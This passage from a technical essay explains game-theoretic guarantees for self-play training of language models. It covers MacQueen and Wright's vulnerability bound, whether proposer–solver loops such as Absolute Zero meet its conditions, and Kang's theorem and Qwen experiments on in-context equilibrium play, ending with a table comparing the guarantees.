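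A coarse correlated equilibrium can also leave every player with no reward. In Absolute Zero, the proposer earns nothing if every attempt at a task fails. Suppose the proposer sets only impossible tasks and the solver would answer any task with nonsense. Both earn nothing, but neither could earn more by changing only its own strategy. They therefore have no regret and are in a Nash equilibrium, which is also a coarse correlated equilibrium.

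### Games that are close to constant-sum

MacQueen and Wright ask when a strategy learned through self-play will hold up against players it didn't train with. They define a strategy's vulnerability as the most its payoff can fall when new opponents replace the strategies learned alongside it. In a two-player constant-sum game, an equilibrium strategy has zero vulnerability.

Their result covers games with any number of players, provided the game is close to a sum of two-player constant-sum games. In such a sum, each pair of players plays its own game, and a player's payoff is its total from all the games it plays. The first condition is that changing each payoff by at most δ would turn the original game into such a sum.

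This isn't enough by itself, as MacQueen and Wright show with a three-player game. Two rivals can each attack the other or attack a third player, who can defend or relax. If the rivals attack each other, the third player can safely relax. A rival who attacked the third player instead would gain β from that player but lose β to the other rival, so nobody benefits from changing strategy alone. But if both rivals switch to attacking the third player at once, that player loses 2β.

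The second condition rules out large losses of this kind. In any near-equilibrium of the sum, no player may be able to gain more than γ within a single pair. If n players then use an algorithm with low regret, the vulnerability of each one's average strategy is at most

(n − 1)γ + 2δ.

MacQueen and Wright tested the idea on a small three-player version of poker, using a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation. Over 30 sets of 30 training runs, δ averaged 0.009 and γ averaged 0.004, which gives a bound of 0.026. On average, the bound was 2.5 times the largest loss they found when they played strategies from different runs against each other.

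These values apply only to the strategies the algorithm learned, not to every possible opponent. Both values were much higher, and strategies were highly vulnerable, in a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can develop private conventions.

### Could a proposer–solver loop meet the conditions?

A proposer and a solver form a single pair, so the second condition is easier to meet. A near-equilibrium of the whole game is automatically a near-equilibrium within the pair, with γ = 4δ, and the bound becomes 6δ. Since the solver's average payoff lies between 0 and 1, the bound is informative only if δ is below 1/6.

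The rewards in Absolute Zero and R-Zero don't meet this requirement. Both give the proposer nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails. The solver earns 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the sum of the two players' rewards differs by 1 between the cases. Making the sums equal requires changing some payoff by at least 1/4, so δ is at least 1/4 and the bound is at least 1.5. Rescaling the proposer's reward doesn't help, because it would still be zero in both cases.

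Search Self-play screens out impossible tasks and gives the proposer 1 − s for the rest, which brings the payoffs much closer to zero-sum. If the screening were perfect and the game were finite, the ordinary zero-sum theorem would apply and the weaker one would be unnecessary.

A second version of MacQueen and Wright's result could be useful for loops in between, because it covers only strategies that self-play learns. If, with these strategies, the solver fails every attempt on at most 10 per cent of tasks, then Absolute Zero's payoffs are within 0.025 of a constant-sum game, by the same arithmetic. If the players also have low regret, the solver's score should fall by at most γ + 0.05 when it attempts tasks written by proposers from other training runs.

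Researchers could test this directly by exchanging proposers between runs. Predicting the result would be harder, because γ depends on how much each role could still gain by changing its strategy, and measuring that requires searching for best responses. They would also have to show that the training has low regret. Even then, the bound would apply only to tasks from similar proposers.

### Models that learn while they play

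A language model can also adapt to an opponent without further training, by reading the record of earlier rounds in its prompt. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that such players eventually approach equilibrium in repeated games if they update their beliefs about the opponent by the rules of probability and their plans eventually come close to the best response to those beliefs.

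Language models choose their words partly at random, so Kang doesn't assume that they always pick the best response. Instead, a player draws one hypothesis about the opponent's strategy according to its current beliefs and responds to that. Payoffs run from 0 to 1, and the expected loss from this shortcut is at most the probability that two such draws would differ. If a player gives one hypothesis a probability of 90 per cent and another 10 per cent, the loss is at most

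1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18.

At 99 and 1 per cent, it is at most 0.02. As the evidence builds up, the randomness matters less.

The conclusion is that, for any ε above zero, play eventually stays within ε of an approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by deviating. The distance between two patterns of play depends mostly on the next few rounds. Two patterns that agree for the next ten rounds are less than 0.001 apart, however much they differ later.

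The theorem depends on strong assumptions:

- The game must not be one like rock-paper-scissors. Among zero-sum games, this excludes every game in which both players have to randomise, where the classical theory of mixed strategies is most useful.
- Each player chooses among a finite list of hypotheses, and the opponent's actual strategy is on the list. The opponent is learning too, so this strategy includes its whole rule for learning.
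- The evidence from play eventually rules out every hypothesis that would call for a different response.
- Each player carries out the plan it has selected.

Kang argues that the small lists in the paper's simulations satisfy the condition on evidence. It is much harder to know whether they would contain an independently developed model's strategy.

In the experiments, two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B played each other in five games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a market in which a seller chooses a product's quality while a buyer decides whether to buy. Each match lasted at least 200 rounds, and after that, each round had a 75 per cent chance of being followed by another. The researcher ran 20 matches per game and compared three ways of choosing a move.

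In the first, the model chose directly. In the second, it predicted the opponent's next move and then chose. In the third, it named a strategy the opponent might be following, and the player used the response that did best in simulations. The table shows how often play in rounds 190 to 200 matched an equilibrium, as a range over the five games. The "named cooperative pattern" is an equilibrium that the prompt described to the players.

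| What counted as success | Direct choice (%) | Predict, then choose (%) | Name a strategy, then plan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium, known payoffs | 0–100 | 100 | 100 |
| Named cooperative pattern, known payoffs | 0 | 0 | 99.5–100 |
| Any equilibrium, unknown payoffs | 69.1–100 | 60–100 | 90.5–100 |
| Named cooperative pattern, unknown payoffs | 0–10 | 0–15 | 72.7–79.1 |

The first measure is easy to satisfy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection count as success, so players moving at random would score about 50 per cent.

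The second row is stronger evidence that planning matters, because all three methods had the same information. But the prompt named the cooperative pattern and told each player that the opponent was likely to follow it, which made the assumption about hypotheses much easier to satisfy. The experiment shows that the method can carry out a suggested plan, but it doesn't show that two unfamiliar models would discover one.

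Kang's theorem is about the behaviour of a model whose weights never change, so it can't show that updating the weights through self-play will lead to an equilibrium. It also covers only the path that play actually takes, so an opponent who suddenly switched to a strategy outside the list could still exploit the model.

### The guarantees side by side

The table includes the results for zero-sum games, minimax regret and faulty verifiers for comparison.

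| Guarantee | Games covered | Main assumptions | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average strategies approach equilibrium | Finite two-player zero-sum games | Low regret and correct scoring | *SPIRAL* reports win rates, not exploitability |
| A solver's largest shortfall against any rival is as small as possible | PAIRED's game with two solvers | The proposer and antagonist play their best joint strategy, training reaches equilibrium, and the verifier is right | None in the original work, which used simulated environments |
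| A near-equilibrium under the verifier is also one under true scoring | Two-player zero-sum games | The verifier's largest error is small | Tests usually measure average error, not the largest |
| The average policy approaches the minimax winner | Preference games | Low regret and a convex set of policies | None in Swamy and colleagues, who used control tasks |
| The last policy approaches equilibrium | Preference games with a penalty for leaving the reference policy | A separate probability for every answer and a known preference model | Munos and colleagues report win rates for a neural version that the proof doesn't cover |
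| The record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium | Any finite game | Low regret for every player | None in MacQueen and Wright |
| Losses against new opponents are limited | Games close to a sum of two-player constant-sum games | Low regret and little to gain within any pair | None in MacQueen and Wright, who used poker and Hanabi |
| Play eventually comes close to equilibrium | Repeated games, except those like rock-paper-scissors | The opponent's strategy is on a finite list, and play reveals enough about it | Kang compared moves with equilibrium play in five games, using lists chosen for the experiment |
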